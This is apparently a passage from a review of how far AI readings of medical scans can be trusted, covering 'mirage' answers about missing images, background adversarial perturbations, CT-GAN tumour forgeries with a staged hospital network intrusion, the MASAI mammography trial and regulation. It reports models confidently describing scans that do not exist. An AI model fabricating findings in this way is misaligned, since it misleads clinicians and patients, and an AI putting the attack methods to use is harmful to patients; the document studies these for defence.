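| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, remaining questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
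| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

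Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without pictures always exceeded the gain from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Its mirage scores on these benchmarks are 47% to 55%, compared with 71% to 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the newer model seems to have benefited more from the pictures.

The strongest evidence against the benchmarks comes from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions held back from training, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used patterns in the text, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result does not show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

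The benchmark instructions also told the models that they had a picture and, for most of the medical questions, that they must choose an answer. Mirage scores therefore mostly measure how much the questions reveal about the answers. The 200 open questions are a better test of whether a model detects that a picture is missing.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as if the picture were there. The added instruction may also have changed its answers in other ways. In either case, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the picture will miss some of them.

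Removing every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without pictures left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The low score is partly an effect of the selection, because the remaining questions are those where clues in the text had led the models to a wrong answer. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The scores of 39% to 73% on the other two benchmarks therefore suggest that the models use pictures, although their answers can also vary by chance. Asadi made a similar point in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, describing the models as very good at both interpreting images and convincing people.

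### Noise, cats and black images

A picture of random noise is more like a fooling image than a missing picture is. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked vision-language models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about findings such as pneumonia. They replaced every chest X-ray with the same picture of random noise, then with the same photograph of a cat. For comparison, they also gave the pictures to a classifier without a language model, which had a separate yes-or-no output for each finding. The table shows how often each system answered "yes".

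| System | Noise | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier | 76.6% | 84.0% |

The classifier reported disease in noise most of the time, whereas three of the vision-language models never did. LLaVA-Med also answered "yes" to every question about real X-rays, so noise does not explain its result. The classifier's rate comes from a single noise picture, and it gives the same answer every time it is asked about the same finding in that picture, so another noise picture could produce a quite different rate. The classifier also had no way to decline to answer.

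A model can answer "no" without recognising that the picture is not a scan. A picture of noise does indeed show no pneumonia, but a doctor who received that answer would conclude that the patient's lungs were clear. Only Gemma 4 often declined to answer. It declined 840 of the questions asked with noise and 1,599 of those asked with a cat picture, where it usually explained that there was no chest. With no picture, Gemma 4 declined every time, while Qwen3-VL answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions. Nobody searched for noise that would produce a "yes", so these results do not show how the models would respond to patterns selected for that purpose.

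Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced X-rays with ones from other patients for whom the correct answer was the opposite. The three models that never answered "yes" to noise changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers. Written reports can weaken the image's influence further. In *ModaLens* (2026), switching the X-ray changed MedGemma 27B's answer in 20.94% of trials without a report and in 4.26% with one. The replacement X-ray usually came from the same patient, so many answers should have stayed the same, but this affects both figures equally.

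Black images produced many more false descriptions in another experiment. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models black images and pictures unrelated to the question. They count an answer as a mirage if the model treats such an image as the one the question is about. By this wider definition, the models gave mirages 45% to 88% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong pictures from the same field and 24% of wrong pictures from other fields.

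The form of the question may explain much of the difference from the noise results. "Is there pneumonia?" can be answered "no", but in one question Ahmed and colleagues asked where the colon is most prominent, which implies that a colon is visible. The model, shown a black image, placed the colon in the upper right. The rates are probably too high, because the automated judge labelled more answers as mirages than human reviewers did. Larger models did somewhat better, with rates in the same model family falling from 45% at 7 billion weights to 28% at 72 billion.

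### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the penalty used in training. If *Q* is the question, *V* the picture and *A* the answer, the most that a model can gain on average by using the picture is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where the first term is the lowest average penalty possible from the question alone and the second is the lowest possible with the picture as well. Suppose that 90% of the training answers to a question are "no". A model that always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. Even perfect reading of the scans could lower this by only 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the answers were evenly split. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so nothing in training rewards a model for declining to answer.

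The researchers therefore also trained the models on black and wrong pictures, with answers that declined the question. Mirage rates fell to between 3% and 18%. The remaining mirages mostly involved wrong pictures from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, a mix-up that is also likely in a hospital. The trained models also declined more valid questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B declined between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs, and another model declined 44% in one run. Training on questions that the correct picture could not answer left a mirage rate of 77%, so the models needed examples with black or wrong pictures.

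### Signals inside the model

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3-VL 32B. They asked each question with and without its picture. If the two answers were nearly the same, they labelled the answer given with the picture "mirage-like". If the model instead noted that the picture was missing, they labelled the answer given with the picture "non-mirage-like". They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from numbers inside the language model.

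To make it harder for the classifiers to rely on wording, the researchers used pairs of rephrased questions about the same picture, one from each group. On radiology questions, the classifiers were right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a classifier that used only the text of the answers. Using the difference between the internal numbers with and without the picture raised accuracy to between 88% and 97%. Part of this improvement follows from the labels, because two nearly identical answers tend to produce similar numbers.

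The labels are also uncertain, because a model can give the same correct answer by reading the scan or by guessing. Ben-Levi and colleagues treat the labels as a proxy for something they cannot observe directly, and they did not test whether the internal signals cause mirages.

They propose that a model produces a mirage either by answering from clues in the text or by forming an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. As evidence, they report that 98% of mirage-like answers on the radiology benchmark were to questions that seemed to require the picture, compared with 50% to 58% on two other benchmarks. But so were 99% of the non-mirage-like answers on the radiology benchmark, so the figure may only reflect the kind of questions in that benchmark. Removing clues from the text would help prevent only the first kind of mirage.

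Detectors that use internal signals can also rely on cues unrelated to the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied captions of everyday photographs, where false objects tend to appear late. Simply treating later words as more suspicious worked almost as well as the best detectors. Several detectors relied heavily on word position and did little better than chance when false objects appeared early. Such a detector could miss a false finding in the first line of a radiology report.

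### Unusual anatomy in real images

Models can also misreport what a clear, unaltered picture shows. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, with simple questions such as how many fingers or kidneys were visible. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 100% on the typical images and zero on the rare ones. The table shows the models' accuracy.

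| Who answered | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

Many of the wrong answers matched typical anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two kidneys in 96% of cases. When a hand had extra fingers, they reported five fingers in 74% of cases.

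The usual remedies made little difference. Accuracy on rare anatomy rose only from 25.0% for the smallest version of Qwen3-VL to 25.9% for the largest. More computation for reasoning changed accuracy by a few points at most. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight and lowered it for the other. When leading models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare cases.

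The errors could come from either the image encoder or the language model. The encoder's numbers differed less between typical and rare anatomy than between body regions, so it may pass on too little detail. But when the prompt wrongly suggested rare anatomy, the models failed on typical images instead, so the text matters too. Mayer and colleagues do not claim to know which matters more.

A general warning that something looks atypical can also be a false finding. When the researchers asked whether anything in an image was atypical, the models flagged most images of both kinds. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro named the actual variant in only 34.1% of the rare cases it flagged. Some of the other images may have contained unrelated abnormalities, so some of the extra warnings may have been correct.

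### Changes outside the diseased area

An attacker can mislead the encoder without changing the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) made faint changes only to the background of medical images and tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, the model's answer changed from a possible mole-like growth to a suspected melanoma. In another, the model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal.

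Ghosh and colleagues prepared the changes on other image encoders, without access to the internals of the two commercial models. The dots in the SPOOK experiments rarely worked on networks other than those they were made for, but Ghosh and colleagues started from real scans and used several encoders at once, which tends to produce changes that work on more than one network.

An automated judge scored each altered scan from 0 to 1 on how well it produced a believable wrong diagnosis. The average was 0.79 for InternVL 8B, an open model, and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are not the share of patients misdiagnosed. Adding random noise or cleaning the image before analysis reduced the attack's effect on open models but did not remove it. The attack depends on correctly separating the diseased area from the background, and it may work less well on pathology slides, which have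 little background.

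## How far AI readings of scans can be trusted

A clinical trial measures how often a medical AI system, usually together with a radiologist, is right about ordinary patients. A system can do well in a trial and still fail every time under attack, because an attack measures how wrong it can be when someone chooses the picture to mislead it.

Suppose that a tool is right about 95% of ordinary scans and wrong about every altered one. If attackers alter a share *q* of all scans, its overall accuracy is

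(1 − *q*) × 95%

If one scan in 10,000 is altered and the system misreads every altered scan, an accuracy of 95% falls to 94.99%. In a trial with 50,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much as this drop. A good trial result is therefore no evidence that a system resists attacks. An accuracy of 0% in an attack experiment also doesn't show how accurate the system is on typical patients.

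### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence on AI's average performance comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists breast screening and colonoscopy as the image-reading tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit, because researchers have run randomised trials in both.

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in European screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

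Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the final results after two years, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

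| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. The 29% increase in detection (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

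The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the data don't support. An expert panel's *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction non-significant.

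The difference in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the extra 65 probably had undetected counterparts in the control group. Some of those will appear at later screenings, and some may grow too slowly ever to cause harm. However, 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive, meaning that they had grown into surrounding tissue, which is evidence against the idea that the AI mostly helped to find harmless ones.

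The MASAI trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's national programme, also found better results with AI. According to the expert panel, screening with AI detected 18% more cancers, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher. The women were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain, but the study's agreement with MASAI makes a real benefit more likely.

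Direct comparisons between AI and radiologists are harder to interpret. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI scored higher than radiologists in experiments where both read a selected set of scans. But AI performed about as well as radiologists when researchers compared it with radiologists' original readings from routine screening. This may be because radiologists do less well in an artificial test than at work.

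### False alarms without an attacker

When a disease is rare, even an accurate tool gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 70 have cancer. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% detects 63 of the cancers and misses 7. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 9,930 healthy women, or about 497. Only 11% of its 560 alarms are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the disease, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

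$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

If the same tool were used on 10,000 patients at a clinic where 3,000 had cancer, it would give 2,700 correct alarms and 350 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. Raising its specificity to the 98.5% measured in MASAI would also make alarms more reliable, by cutting the false ones among the 10,000 screened women from 497 to 149.

An attacker would have to alter hundreds of mammograms to cause as many false alarms as this tool produces on its own, so ordinary errors are the larger risk for most patients. Screening programmes expect these errors and recall women for further tests before treating anyone. But an attacker can choose the patient and the diagnosis, and can hide a disease so that the patient gets no further tests.

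### Who could alter a scan, and why

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists motives for altering medical scans, including money, revenge and politics. To commit insurance fraud, a person could take out disability insurance, stage a car accident and then add a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan. Someone could also add a tumour to a political candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw. A blackmailer could alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. The paper also lists sabotaging a competitor's research, falsifying one's own, and murder.

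People who tamper with scans would need different kinds of access depending on their aim. A researcher falsifying a study may already have the files, in which case hospital network security would not stop them. Someone committing insurance fraud needs to change only one record, and Mirsky and colleagues expect a small clinic to be a much easier target than a hospital. A blackmailer or political attacker has to get into someone else's system.

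Hospitals store and distribute scans through a network called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Mirsky and colleagues used a public search engine for connected devices and found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. An attacker could also reach an internal network through an infected email, a weak wireless connection or an employee. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders.

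They then tested one hospital's security, with its permission. At night, they waited for the cleaning staff to open the doors, found the CT scanner's room and connected a cheap, palm-sized computer between the scanner's workstation and the network. They installed it in 30 seconds and hid it under a floor panel. They could control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

To check that they could intercept scans, the researchers scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images over the network twice, unencrypted both times, although one of the connections was supposed to be secure. Within ten minutes, their interception device also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. The test covered one hospital several years ago, so it doesn't show how many hospitals are vulnerable today. But the company that supplied the software had more than 2,000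 installations and told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

The break-in was staged, and the attacks on medical classifiers and vision-language models were laboratory experiments. They show what an attacker could do, but none of them documents a real attack on a diagnostic AI. A real attack could have gone unnoticed, because a convincing forgery looks like an ordinary scan and a hospital without a way to check its files would have little chance of discovering it.

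### Forged tumours in CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues made their forgeries with two generative networks, one that adds lung tumours and one that removes them. A CT scan is a three-dimensional picture that can contain over 157 million points, so their program cuts out a cube only 32 points wide around the chosen place. It blanks out the cube's centre, and one of the networks fills the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. The program then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. It needs no human help, so it could run as malicious software inside the hospital's computer network.

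Three radiologists with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were forged. The researchers gave the same scans to an AI that had won a major competition for detecting lung cancer. The table shows how many patients each misdiagnosed.

| Scans | Number | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy, unaltered | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
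| Cancer, unaltered | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, tumours added | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer, tumours removed | 30 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 diagnoses of unaltered scans and 170 in 180 diagnoses of forged ones, so their average accuracy on real scans did not indicate how they would do on forgeries. Mirsky and colleagues write that the forgeries fooled the AI completely, but the AI still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the researchers had tried to remove from the scans.

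The error is mostly in the picture rather than in how the radiologists or the AI read it, as with the mammograms to which Zhou and colleagues added tumours.

The researchers next told the radiologists about the forgeries and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists recognised the forgery in only 2 of 30 judgements about places where the program had removed a tumour. They also suspected a removal in 5 of 23 judgements about untouched places. They did better with added tumours, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that gave several away, but 70% of these forgeries still succeeded according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction.

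Simple copying worked much less well. The researchers automatically pasted real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans. A radiologist who knew about the forgeries identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours did not match the surrounding tissue or the scan's noise. Training people to spot forgeries may therefore help against crude methods, but it offers little protection as they improve.

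In a hospital, a doctor could also look at earlier scans or take a biopsy. The radiologists agreed that a third of the tumours added to the scans called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and a biopsy would find no cancer. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous, because a normal result usually leads to no further tests.

### When a human reader helps

A radiologist would immediately notice static or scattered dots in place of a scan, so a fooling image is of little use to someone with access to a hospital's files. The exception is when the AI's answer takes effect before anyone looks at the picture, as in programs that sort scans by urgency.

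An invisible perturbation doesn't visibly change the anatomy in a scan, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently can still disagree with the AI. In a mirage, the AI reports on a scan that doesn't exist. A doctor who tries to open the scan will discover this, but one who reads only the AI's report gets no such warning.

This protection depends on the radiologist forming an independent opinion, and seeing the AI's answer can make that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI and asked them to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms were. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures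 were 82% and 46%.

An average can hide this effect. If the suggestions are wrong for one patient in 20, the least experienced group would be right for

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of patients, only three percentage points less than with perfect suggestions. Under an attack that makes every suggestion wrong, the figure would be 20%. Following the AI can therefore be a good habit on average and still remove the protection that a human reader is supposed to provide.

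The radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's marks, and the false-positive rate did not rise. Automation bias may still have affected individual readings, but it did not cancel out the benefit. The trial measured the result of mostly useful advice, unlike experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice to measure how far they will follow it.

### Checks that a hospital can make

No single check covers every kind of failure.

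| Problem | What the radiologist sees | Most useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static, or the wrong body part | Obviously the wrong picture | Input screening |
| Missing scan | Nothing, if they open the file | Confirming that the scan arrived |
| Invisible perturbation | An ordinary scan | Image integrity, independent reading |
| Forged tumour | A convincing tumour | Image integrity |
| Ordinary AI error | An ordinary scan | Independent reading, local testing |

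Before the AI runs, a program can use simple rules to check that a file is present, that it comes from the right kind of scanner, and that the body part and patient match the request. A trained filter can then reject unfamiliar images. Together, these checks should catch most accidental mix-ups, although an attacker who knows about the filter may be able to get past it.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend protecting scans from tampering by encrypting them in transit and having the scanner add a digital signature. The scanner calculates a short code from the whole file and signs it with a secret key. The viewing program recalculates the code and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so the check detects a forged tumour and an invisible perturbation equally well.

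The standard file format for medical images supports digital signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital network that used them. A signature helps only if the programs that receive the file check it, including the AI as well as the radiologist's viewer. It cannot reveal a change made before the scanner signed the file, and it is no evidence that the AI's diagnosis is right. Software that looks for traces of forgery is a weaker alternative. One method developed for photographs did not work on the forged CT scans without modification, because reconstructing a CT image changes the noise the method relies on.

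A radiologist can make an independent reading by recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. This makes disagreements visible, but it takes time and may lose some of the benefit of having the AI mark suspicious places. In the MASAI trial, the reduction in radiologists' workload came mostly from having only one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms. An error or attack that lowered a mammogram's risk score would therefore also remove its second reader. A hospital could send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist to see what the first one and the AI had missed.

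Local testing checks whether a tool works with the hospital's own patients and machines, where shortcuts learned elsewhere may fail. Nearly every patient in a screening programme is healthy, so false alarms are easy to measure but sensitivity is much harder. If a tool detects 63 of the 70 cancers among 10,000 women, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 81% to 95%. Even a fairly large local test could therefore miss a substantial weakness, and some of the missed cancers would be discovered only years later.

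Software updates make earlier tests less informative. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography program on past screenings. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update seems to be an improvement, but it could change how many women are sent to a second reader, so a hospital should test each version before relying on it.

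After installation, staff can monitor how often the AI flags a scan, how often radiologists disagree with it, and how many recalled patients turn out to be ill. A sudden change could come from a new scanner, a software update or a different mix of patients. Staff can use these averages to find ordinary failures that affect many people, but not to detect an attack on a single patient's scan.

### Rules in the United States

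The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, in February 2026. It covers a device's design and labelling, and the documents that manufacturers should submit before selling the device. The guidance recommends security controls but does not mandate specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*.

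A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 deals with AI more directly. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the threats it names include corrupted training data and inputs crafted to deceive a model. Such inputs include both adversarial perturbations and fooling images. The FDA has listed a final version among its planned guidance. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that the agency recommends adversarial training, input verification, anomaly detection and continuous performance monitoring.

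In August 2025, the FDA also issued guidance on plans in which manufacturers of AI devices describe future changes and how they will assess them. FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. A manufacturer can therefore choose other methods, but it must still satisfy the FDA that its device is safe and effective.

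### Rules in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Where appropriate, manufacturers will have to take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the law calls adversarial examples. They will also have to state in the instructions how accurate and robust the system was in testing.

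Other articles cover some of the checks described above. A system must be able to record events automatically, and its design must allow people to oversee it and override its answers. Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires manufacturers to enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of it. But a warning in the instructions may do little to prevent this bias if the radiologist sees the AI's answer before looking at the scan.

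The Act does not set a minimum accuracy under attack. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure it. This makes it hard to tell whether a system meets the standard, since a system that withstands one set of attacks can fail against a stronger one.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most medical AI falls under the later date. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk under Annex I if an outside body must assess it before sale, as with most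 software that helps with diagnosis. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves fall outside this rule.

The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted AI requirements for medical devices to come only through existing device laws, to avoid two sets of rules. The final regulation made this change for machinery but not for medical devices. However, it allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

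A system on the market before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Hospitals could therefore keep using older AI for years without the AI Act's robustness duties applying to it, although existing device laws still apply. The rules may change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.
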